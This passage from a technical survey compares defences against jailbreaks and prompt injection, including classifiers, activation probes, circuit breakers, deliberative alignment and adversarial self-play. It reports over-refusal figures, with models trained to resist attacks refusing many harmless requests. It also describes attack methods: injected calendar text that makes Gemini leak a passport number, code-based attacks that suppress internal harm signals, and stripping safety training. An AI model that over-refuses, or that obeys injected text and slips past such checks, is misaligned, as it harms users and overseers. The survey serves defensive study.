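| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper claims a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, the design that used the most compute. Compared with the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

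The improvement in refusals depends even more on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. These rates also include correct refusals, so they are not strictly false positive rates.

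The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one is encouraging but not conclusive. The reward programme for the cascade without probes also produced no fully detailed universal jailbreak, but outside experts later broke that system.

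### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes on its live models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the input, whereas Anthropic's also read the answer. Harmful requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work, which is much more common.

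Long prompts were the main problem. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts to save compute, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful request barely changed the average. Using the highest score instead can cause false alarms, since a very long harmless prompt has many places where the score could spike. One probe that did this flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

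The design they selected takes a weighted average over each group of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training a probe on long prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but theirs has two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and only the prompts in between go to a prompted language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

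The probes did much worse against attacks in less familiar forms. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard, missed 14% and 21% respectively. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. The code-based attack that Chua, Wu and colleagues found also conflicts with that argument, because it suppressed the internal signals of harm. Anthropic's low attack success rates may be due in large part to its training data, its different subject and the separate classifier that checks what the probe flags. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, since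 Google counted missed prompts and Anthropic counted harmful answers.

Probes also have the practical disadvantage that their weights fit the activations of one target model, and retraining that model can change what its activations mean. The developer may then have to train a new probe, choose new thresholds and repeat the tests. Training a simple probe takes little compute, but testing it against human attackers takes a lot of work. A separate classifier reads only text, so it can keep working when the target model changes, although new kinds of answers or attacks may still require an update.

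## Training the target model to resist attack

A guard model usually does not make the target model harder to jailbreak, so a prompt that gets past the guard can exploit the same weaknesses as before. Training can reduce those weaknesses. Ordinary safety training uses a fixed collection of harmful requests with suitable answers. Adversarial training also uses attacks, and new ones are found as the model changes.

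### A search inside a training loop

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image recognition. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *Δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a harmful request, *y* is a safe response and *θ* is the target model's weights. *δ* is an attacker's change to the request, and *Δ* is the set of changes the attacker may make. *L* is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give the safe response, and E is the average over the training examples.

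The inner problem, the maximum, is to find the change that does the most damage while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem, the minimum, is to adjust the weights so that the model responds safely despite that change, which now stays fixed. Training alternates between the two because an attack that worked on the old weights may fail on the new ones.

This training protects the model only against the kinds of change in *Δ*, and how well it does so depends on how well the inner search finds the worst of them. The search is slow for text because a program can't alter a word slightly and see whether the attack improves, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that finding a single attack took hours in some earlier work.

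### Attack strings and perturbed activations

R2D2, a method from 2024, trains a model on attack strings from GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared an R2D2 version of Mistral 7B with the ordinary one. GCG's success rate was 8% on the R2D2 model and 89% on the ordinary model. The training also helped against some attacks that were not used in it, cutting AutoDAN's success rate from 93% to 21%. But it did little against PAIR's prose jailbreaks, whose success rate fell only from 70% to 60%.

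The R2D2 model also scored lower on MT-Bench, the test of ordinary answers, with 6.00 out of 10 against the ordinary model's 7.60. Robustness training may not have caused the whole gap, because the R2D2 model had otherwise received only supervised fine-tuning.

A faster approach changes the tokens' embeddings by small amounts, in whatever direction most increases the loss, instead of searching for real text. C-AdvIPO, a method listed by Chen and colleagues, trains on such changes, as STShield does for its verdicts. Latent adversarial training changes the activations deeper in the network instead. The hope is that a model that withstands these artificial changes will also withstand the smaller set that real prompts can produce.

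Liu and colleagues tested a latent method on two models and found that it almost eliminated harmful answers but also made the models refuse ordinary requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% of prompts before the method was applied and 0.4% after. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and different settings might have caused fewer refusals.

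### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' own method, circuit breaking, has no inner search. They reasoned that an attacker can ask for a harmful answer in endless ways, but the model must represent the harmful content internally every time. If training disrupts that representation, it shouldn't matter how the attack works.

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers to them. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that sound harmful and, for Llama 3, examples of correct refusals. For models that already refuse well, the researchers deleted the requests from the circuit-breaker set. The requests would have put the model in the internal state of a refusal, but the circuit breaker has to act after an attack has got past the refusal.

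A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. Let *h*₀ be its activations on a piece of text and *h* those of the model in training. For harmful text, the loss is

*L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*))

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations away from their original direction until nothing of it is left. For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two:

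*L*ᵣ = ‖*h*₀ − *h*‖

This preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. The total loss is *c*ₛ*L*ₛ + *c*ᵣ*L*ᵣ, and the weights *c*ₛ and *c*ᵣ change during training so that only the first term counts at the start and both count equally by the end. When a jailbreak leads the finished model into a harmful answer, the answer should break down into nonsense or a refusal.

The averages below cover plain harmful requests and nine attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer.

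| Model | Average attack success | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 88.7% | 69.5% | 95.0% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, R2D2 | 31.7% | 7.8% | 59.9% | 46.9% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 23.3% | 4.9% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 44.5% | 18.7% | 84.9% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 8.00 |

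On these figures, circuit breakers protected better than R2D2 against most of the attacks and barely reduced the model's ordinary ability. Later tests were much less favourable. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) disputed the robustness claims. Nasr and colleagues tested a set of defences that included circuit breaking and broke most of them. When Liu and colleagues applied circuit breaking to Qwen2.5 7B, a set of fixed jailbreaks succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% without it.

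The method also relies on the possibly too optimistic assumption that harmful content looks much the same inside the model however the attacker obtains it. The code-based attack that Chua, Wu and colleagues studied produced only weak internal signs of harm, even in the answer.

### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a different kind of training, which the company used for o1 and its other reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The paper attributes jailbreaks and over-refusal to two features of ordinary safety training. The model has to respond without time to think about a difficult request, and it has to infer the rules from labelled examples without being shown the rules themselves.

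Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, and the model reasons about a request with the rules in view and then answers.
3. A scoring model that can also read the rules rates the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model must now recall the rules from memory in its chain of thought.
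5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers new requests, and the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

People write the rules, but they don't have to write or label the example answers. In OpenAI's illustration, a user sends a request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request, identifies the trick and refers to the rule about helping people break the law. It then refuses. SAGE, the set of instructions to check a prompt for harm, is meant to produce similar behaviour without changing the model's weights.

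OpenAI (2024), in its system card for o1, compared the model with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult forbidden requests handled safely | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic real conversations handled safely | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless prompts in XSTest answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Forbidden requests with images handled safely | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

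On text, o1 was safer than GPT-4o and less likely to refuse harmless requests. On images, it was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also reports clear gains on four sets of known jailbreaks. The largest gain was on StrongREJECT, which OpenAI scored using the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best on each request. Because o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways, the comparison can't show how much of this came from deliberative alignment.

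OpenAI also trained o1 to prioritize the system prompt over a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions over a user's. The gains were uneven. When the system prompt told the model to act as a maths tutor and not reveal the answer, o1 resisted users' tricks 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. But when the system prompt told the model not to say a certain phrase and a developer tried to trick it into doing so, o1 resisted 70% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o.

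Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a cheaper version of deliberative alignment for open-weight models. A teacher model that can reason writes the training examples, and a student model without that ability trains on them. Pathmanathan and Huang paired seven teachers with six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students, and a weak teacher could seriously harm its student. Qwen2.5 14B lost about half of its score on tests of general ability after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

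The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that first got an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. Internally, the unsafe answers looked more like those of the student before training, which suggests that training had not fully removed the old behaviour. Choosing the answer least like the original model's lowered attack success rates by 28% to 35% in relative terms. This method requires eight answers per request, and it lowered scores on two tests of ability by 8% and 11%. The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, selected the training examples and judged the results, so some of the measured safety may reflect its biases.

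### Training against an attacker that learns

Since 2025, several groups have returned to the two-level problem with a better inner search. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks while the target model learns to resist them. The attacks are readable prose, so *Δ* includes jailbreaks like PAIR's, against which R2D2 helped little.

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, has one model play both roles. Each round goes as follows:

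1. As attacker, the model receives a plain request and rewrites it. It must make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request is for.
2. As target, it answers the rewritten request. In each role it reasons first, and the other role never sees that reasoning.
3. A classifier labels the rewritten request as harmful or not, the answer as harmful or not, and the answer as a refusal or not.
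4. The target role earns a reward for a harmless answer, and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker role earns the reverse.

If *r* is the score for the attacker's prompt *a* and the target's answer *d*, the two roles play the game

min over *π*ₐ of max over *π*𝒹 of E[*r*(*a*, *d*)]

where *π*ₐ and *π*𝒹 are the ways the attacker and target behave. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, at which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the target answers every prompt safely. The proof depends on a bare refusal scoring zero. The target can then always get at least zero by refusing. If some prompt still led to an answer below zero, the attacker would gain by sending it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that real training is unlikely to get there exactly. "Safely" also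 means only that the scoring model approves.

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 requests, half of them harmless. The abstract reports safety improvements of up to 95%, a relative figure that matches a test of plain harmful requests on which Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests, the rates fell less in relative terms but by many more percentage points. For example, the same model's rate on WildJailbreak, a large collection of such requests, fell from 68% to 21%.

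Training on the game alone made the models worse at conversation. Qwen2.5 14B's AlpacaEval win rate against a GPT-4o model fell from 37% to 21%. Mixing in ordinary instructions, answered by the original model, restored the win rate to 38% but raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 27% to 37%. Training the target role on fixed attacks, with the same ordinary instructions, gave an attack success rate of 51%. An attacker that adapts therefore helped on WildJailbreak, although the two methods did equally well on the DAN prompts.

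Attacks that adapted to the trained models succeeded more often than the averages suggest. On Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam lowered PAIR's success rate from 31% to 19%, but it lowered the rate for X-Teaming, which works over several turns, only from 88% to 80%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may be why it helps so little against multi-turn attacks.

#### Separate attacker and target models

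*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) makes two objections to this design. The attacker and target shouldn't share weights, because a model that can write good attacks will by definition produce harmful text when prompted the right way. Their rewards also shouldn't be exact opposites, because the attacker would then win whenever the target produces gibberish, which teaches the target nothing about harmful requests.

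In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the target answer harmful requests helpfully and avoid answering harmless ones. The attacker writes two versions of each request, and the target answers each version twice. A judge model then picks the better answer in each pair and the more successful of the two attacks. These choices are used to train the target and the attacker, respectively. Paulus and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores out of ten because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring consistently.

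If *g* is the better answer to prompt *x* and *b* the worse one, the target's loss is

−log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*g*|*x*)/*π*₀(*g*|*x*)) − log(*π*(*b*|*x*)/*π*₀(*b*|*x*))])

where *π* is the probability that the target gives an answer, *π*₀ is the probability under the model before training, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant *β* was 0.1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely, and the worse one less likely, than in the original model.

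The researchers then ran existing attack tools directly against the trained models. With Qwen2.5 7B as the target, PAIR's success rate fell from 45% to 7%. TAP, which explores many rewrites of a prompt and drops the weak ones, fell from 49% to 10%, and GCG fell from 62% to 25%. The weaker result for GCG is understandable, since the attacker model writes only readable text and the researchers expect other tools to filter out gibberish.

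General ability hardly changed, and scores on one test of answering difficult user questions rose. Over-refusal increased more in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that Qwen answered fell from 100% to 94%, while Llama's share fell from 99% to 70%. The paper describes compliance as "slightly decreased", which does not fit the Llama result. Llama also remained weak against the DAN prompts, which succeeded 49% of the time before training and 42% after.

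Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. These are attack success rates on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights, not an average over recent steps, write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

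The method's main idea is to train the attacker and target against each other, but this made less difference than the form of the judge's verdicts or weight averaging, which steadies training. Training against an attacker that never improved still gave most of the benefit.

#### Giving the attacker a head start

Microsoft's Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that Paulus and colleagues had found unstable for this purpose. It makes several attempts at the same request and compares each score *r* with the average *m* of the group:

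*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, nothing stands out and the model learns nothing from them.

A weak attacker is of little use in training because if the target deflects every attack from the start, its scores are all alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first, against GPT-4.1, and then alternate between training the attacker and the target. Their method, AdvGRPO, also scores the target's helpfulness on harmless requests, so that it can't score well by refusing everything. Without the first stage, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 32% instead of 22%, and it varied much more between runs. A larger attacker also lowered the rate from 32% to 21% in the main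 experiment.

The attacker settled on a few ways of presenting a request, and two techniques meant to vary its output did not solve the problem. The researchers suspect that this is why the target still did badly on the DAN prompts, which look different from anything the attacker wrote.

All three studies trained Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, as each study measured them, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

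| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 28% → 16% | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% | 99% → 98% |
| AdvGame | 32% → 5% | 70% → 9% | 36% → 10% | 100% → 94% |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 19% → 5% | 86% → 21% | 39% → 24% | 99% → 89% |

The starting rates differ for the same model because the studies used different judges and sets of prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless compare their results directly with figures copied from the AdvGame paper. Comparing the size of the drop within each row is safer, and by that measure AdvGame did best. WildJailbreak is a fairly easy test for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame because both took their training requests from it. AdvGRPO's target models faced only fixed collections of attacks, so there is less evidence about how they would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

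These are small models from 2024, and the attack tools ran with modest budgets, but the drop in PAIR's success rate from 45% to 7% is still large, and the loss of general ability was small. R2D2 did not reduce PAIR's success rate as much, and it caused a greater loss of general ability.

### Robustness training for reasoning models

A model that reasons before it answers may be better able to recognize a disguised harmful request, but it can also learn to react to superficial features of a prompt instead of its purpose. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes training that tries to remove such shortcuts from reasoning models. It reports how often 7B models withstood three attacks, and the table shows these results converted to attack success rates. RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 are earlier efforts to make reasoning models safer.

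| Training | PAIR | GCG | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 16% | 16% | 8% | 13.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 6% | 11% | 2% | 6.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30% | 8% | 14% | 17.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, shortcuts removed | 14% | 5% | 6% | 8.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4% | 16% | 2% | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, shortcuts removed | 0% | 5% | 2% | 2.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning already did about as well as the better of the two earlier efforts. Removing shortcuts helped with both kinds of training, with the largest gains against PAIR after supervised fine-tuning and against GCG after reinforcement learning.

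Other recent results are similar or better. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) uses reinforcement learning with several separate safety rewards. It lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's fixed prompts against Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model, from 16% to zero.

The training examples need not be about safety. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) describes training models on trick questions that a reader who answers too quickly will get wrong. This training made models harder to jailbreak in most settings and made later safety training more effective. After both kinds of training, models more often made judgments about safety before they began planning a harmful answer. The models also refused more harmless requests, and the trick questions alone made them worse at some reasoning tasks.

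Safety training can make a model easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% chance of success. The GCG attack never reached that level against the ordinary Qwen3 4B, but it did so with about 233 trillion arithmetic operations against a version trained with reinforcement learning for safety. The same training helped against another attack, though mostly on requests for disinformation or expert advice. An average over all requests and attacks could hide both the greater vulnerability to GCG and the uneven protection against the other attack.

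A demanding test is to train a new attacker against each defended model, as *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning against one target, then tries to obtain each of 85 forbidden behaviours in eight separate sessions of five rounds, for a total of 3,400 attempts. Most of the results above come from fixed prompts or standard attack tools, so they probably understate what an attacker with time to study the model could achieve.

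### What training buys and costs

After training, the operator doesn't have to run, store or wait for a second model. Every copy of the target model carries the protection, including copies on machines that the developer doesn't control. Most of the computing is done once, during training. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a much larger target would need far more. The saving per request is smaller if the method relies on reasoning, because the model then writes extra text before every answer, even when the request is harmless.

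A rule is harder to change when it is trained into the target model than when a guard enforces it. Anthropic can add a category to its classifiers' constitution and retrain a small model. Deliberative alignment puts the rules in the target model's weights, so OpenAI would have to generate new examples, train the target again, and check that nothing else had changed. Any probes that read the target's activations might need retraining too.

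*GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) lists expensive retraining, over-refusal and lost ability as the usual drawbacks of training-time defences. The paper proposes an inference-time defence, but the experiments here largely support it on over-refusal. Loss of ability is less of a problem than it was with R2D2, provided that the training includes enough ordinary requests. Over-refusal is also harder to correct in a target model than in a guard, because an operator can quickly raise the threshold of a guard that flags too much, whereas a target model that refuses too much needs more training.

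Further training can also remove protection that was trained into a model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier Microsoft research that removed the safety training from a wide range of models with a single harmful prompt and a few steps of GRPO, the same kind of training they use to strengthen safety.

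## Guards and training tested on the same model

Most of the results so far come from papers that tested one kind of defence, each with its own target models, attacks and judges, so they can't show whether a guard or robustness training protects a given model better. A few experiments have tested both against the same attacks, and the most detailed comes from Google DeepMind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tried to protect Gemini 2.0 with external defences. They then tested Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks, and added one of the external defences to it.

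### Stealing a passport number

The attacks are prompt injections against an assistant that can use tools. Each test conversation contains something private, such as the user's passport number. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event that contains the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working tool call that passes the private information to the attacker.

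The attacker can't see the conversation, so a single injected text has to work on many users. For each scenario, the researchers wrote 2,000 conversations. Three automated attacks used some of these to search for an effective text. The attack success rate is the share of 500 other conversations in which the best text worked. Two of the attacks, TAP and Actor-Critic, write readable prose, while Beam Search adds random tokens.

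Gemini 2.0 Flash had little resistance of its own. In every scenario, at least one attack found a text that worked on over 70% of the test conversations, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

### Eight external defences

To limit computation, the researchers compared external defences in only one scenario, in which an attacker uses a calendar event to try to obtain the user's passport number. They tested each defence against fixed attacks, which used texts that the search had found against the undefended model, and against adaptive attacks, for which they ran the search again with the defence in place. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

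| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes prompt injection and gives examples before the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text with special tokens | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
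| Perplexity filter | Flags text that looks garbled | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether it has met an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has another model compare Gemini's response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has another model compare Gemini's response with the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight, the researchers suspect that the defence gave the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. A real attacker could try both kinds of text, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide. By that standard, the retrieved-data classifier let through 68% of attacks, not 15%. Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier gave strong protection.

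Both defences suit this task unusually well. The warning forbids exactly what the attacker wants, but it could also stop a user with a good reason to share private information. The user-instruction classifier never receives the attacker's text, and it can easily distinguish giving away a passport number from summarising a meeting. The classification would be harder if the user had asked Gemini to forward some emails and the injection changed only the recipient. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate tool calls.

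The researchers did measure false alarms for some of the other guards, using harmless spam emails with the older Gemini 1.5 as the target. The retrieved-data classifier flagged 82% of responses from the Flash version and 31% from the larger Pro version. Self-reflection flagged none from Flash and 2% from Pro. The researchers attribute the classifier's false alarms to its original training to detect offensive or dangerous content, some of which probably resembled spam.

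### Training Gemini on the attacks

The adversarial training for Gemini 2.5 used the two best external defences, the warning and the user-instruction classifier. The researchers generated thousands of successful injections in varied conversations and had the model respond to them with the warning in place. They used the classifier to discard any response that still obeyed the attacker. Google combined fine-tuning on the remaining responses with reinforcement learning, in effect teaching the model to behave as if the warning were always there.

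The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar scenario tests whether the resistance carries over to a new tool. These are the success rates of adaptive attacks without any external defence.

| Scenario and model | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
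| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that the paper incorrectly calls a 47% reduction. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and the best method still succeeded 54% of the time with email and 95% with the calendar. Training stopped almost all attacks that use random tokens but was much less effective against those written in prose.

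A test with fixed attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look far more robust. The researchers tried 1,799 prompts containing injections written against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were not in the training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

The training caused no obvious loss of ability, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. But the researchers published no results for a Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the other differences between the two generations. They suspect the newer model's greater ability made it easier to attack in prose, which would mean the training helped more than it appears to in the table.

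### Adding the warning to the trained model

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 the same warning that had protected Gemini 2.0. They tested it in the calendar scenario against TAP, the most successful attack on Gemini 2.5.

| Model | No external defence | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The trained model with the warning did better than either defence alone, but nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. The warning lowered the rate by about 89 percentage points on both models, while the models differed by only about 5 points with or without it. Even that difference may not come from the adversarial training, because a newer model might follow a warning better anyway. The result also covers only one attack in one scenario, and another run of the search might have found a more effective text against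 either system.

This is weak evidence for combining guard models with training, because the warning is an instruction in the prompt, not a guard model. The user-instruction classifier, which is a guard model, held TAP's success rate to 3.0% on Gemini 2.0 without adversarial training. The paper doesn't report how the classifier performed with Gemini 2.5.

### An earlier test on one forbidden subject

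In December 2024, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* compared the two kinds of defence against jailbreaks. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reasoned that it should be easier to block one kind of request than everything a developer forbids, and they chose requests for help with making a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful only if it went beyond what Wikipedia provides and gave enough detail to build a lethal device.

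People judged which answers were harmful, because if an automated judge did this, an operator could use the same judge as a guard and it would score perfectly by definition. The same concern applies to many tests of guards.

The researchers tested seven commercial models with ordinary safety training, from the Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. They also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 on 3,725 known attacks, mixed with different amounts of harmless material. They tested five existing classifiers and one of their own as guards.

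They measured the models by attack success rate but the classifiers by over-refusal. For each classifier, they set the threshold low enough to block every successful jailbreak and then counted how many harmless AlpacaEval requests it refused. They considered a classifier broken if it refused more than 5% of these requests.

| Attack | Safety-trained models: attack success | Adversarially trained models: attack success | Existing classifiers: harmless requests refused | New classifier: harmless requests refused |
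|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 known jailbreaks | 0–7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PAIR | 0–2% | 0% | 0–6% | 0.1% |
| Hand-written attack | 20–100% | 10–60% | 0.2–96% | 0.1% |
| Random search | 0–100% | 0–97% | 23–100% | 0.1% |
| Prompt injection against the classifier | – | – | 31–100% | 0.1% |

Adversarial training stopped the known jailbreaks and the similar ones PAIR generated, but all three trained versions failed against the hand-written attack. The version trained on the largest share of attacks resisted the random search completely but did worst against the hand-written attack. That ranking is uncertain because the researchers graded only ten answers per model for that attack.

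GPT-4o, a more capable classifier when prompted to act as a guard, detected the hand-written attack that fooled most of the others. But it followed a prompt injection so completely that blocking the injection would have meant refusing every harmless request.

Wang and colleagues designed their classifier to fix this. A program first alters and marks the user's request and the target model's answer so that the classifier can distinguish them from its own instructions. The classifier reads the two together, and GPT-4o then works through a checklist in writing. The system blocks the answer if any item indicates harm, or if GPT-4o's reply departs from the required format, which may mean that an attacker has interfered with it.

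This classifier withstood thousands of automated attacks. Human attackers beat it six times in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used what they learned to improve its prompt, so its good scores partly reflect tuning against the same sorts of attack. It still failed consistently against one of the 321 known jailbreaks. Because it gives a yes-or-no verdict with no threshold to adjust, it could block that jailbreak only by refusing everything, which is why the table shows 100%. That figure is misleading, because the classifier stopped the other 320.

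Every defence in the study had a weakness, but the results can't show which kind was better, because attack success rates and over-refusal rates measure different things. Anthropic later used the idea of judging a request and its answer together in its trained exchange classifier. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025 also broke defences of both kinds.

### Filters against training in 2026

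*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. The researchers tested seven existing defences and a new one, RETA, on two small open-weight models, using the AgentDojo tasks. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the six adaptive attacks covered only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3 4B, averaged over the attacks.

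| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | User tasks completed under fixed attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 32.1% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Sandwiching | Reminder in the prompt | 17.1% | 16.3% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Guard model | 10.3% | 27.9% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Guard model | 3.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 3.5% | 12.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
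| RETA | Training | 2.9% | 2.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |

The guard PIGuard worked as well against fixed attacks as Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard was no better than having no defence, while Meta-SecAlign still cut successful attacks by more than half. The order was the same on Llama 3.1 8B, where adaptive attacks succeeded 14% of the time with no defence, 19% with PIGuard, 5% with Meta-SecAlign and 4% with RETA.

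Under fixed attacks, the trained models also completed far more of their users' tasks than the models with guards, probably because a guard that blocks a suspicious document also blocks information the agent needs, whereas a trained model can read the document and ignore the injection. Under adaptive attacks, the trained models did not consistently do better. Meta-SecAlign completed 69% of the tasks and RETA 56%, compared with 65% for PIGuard and 57% for PromptGuard.

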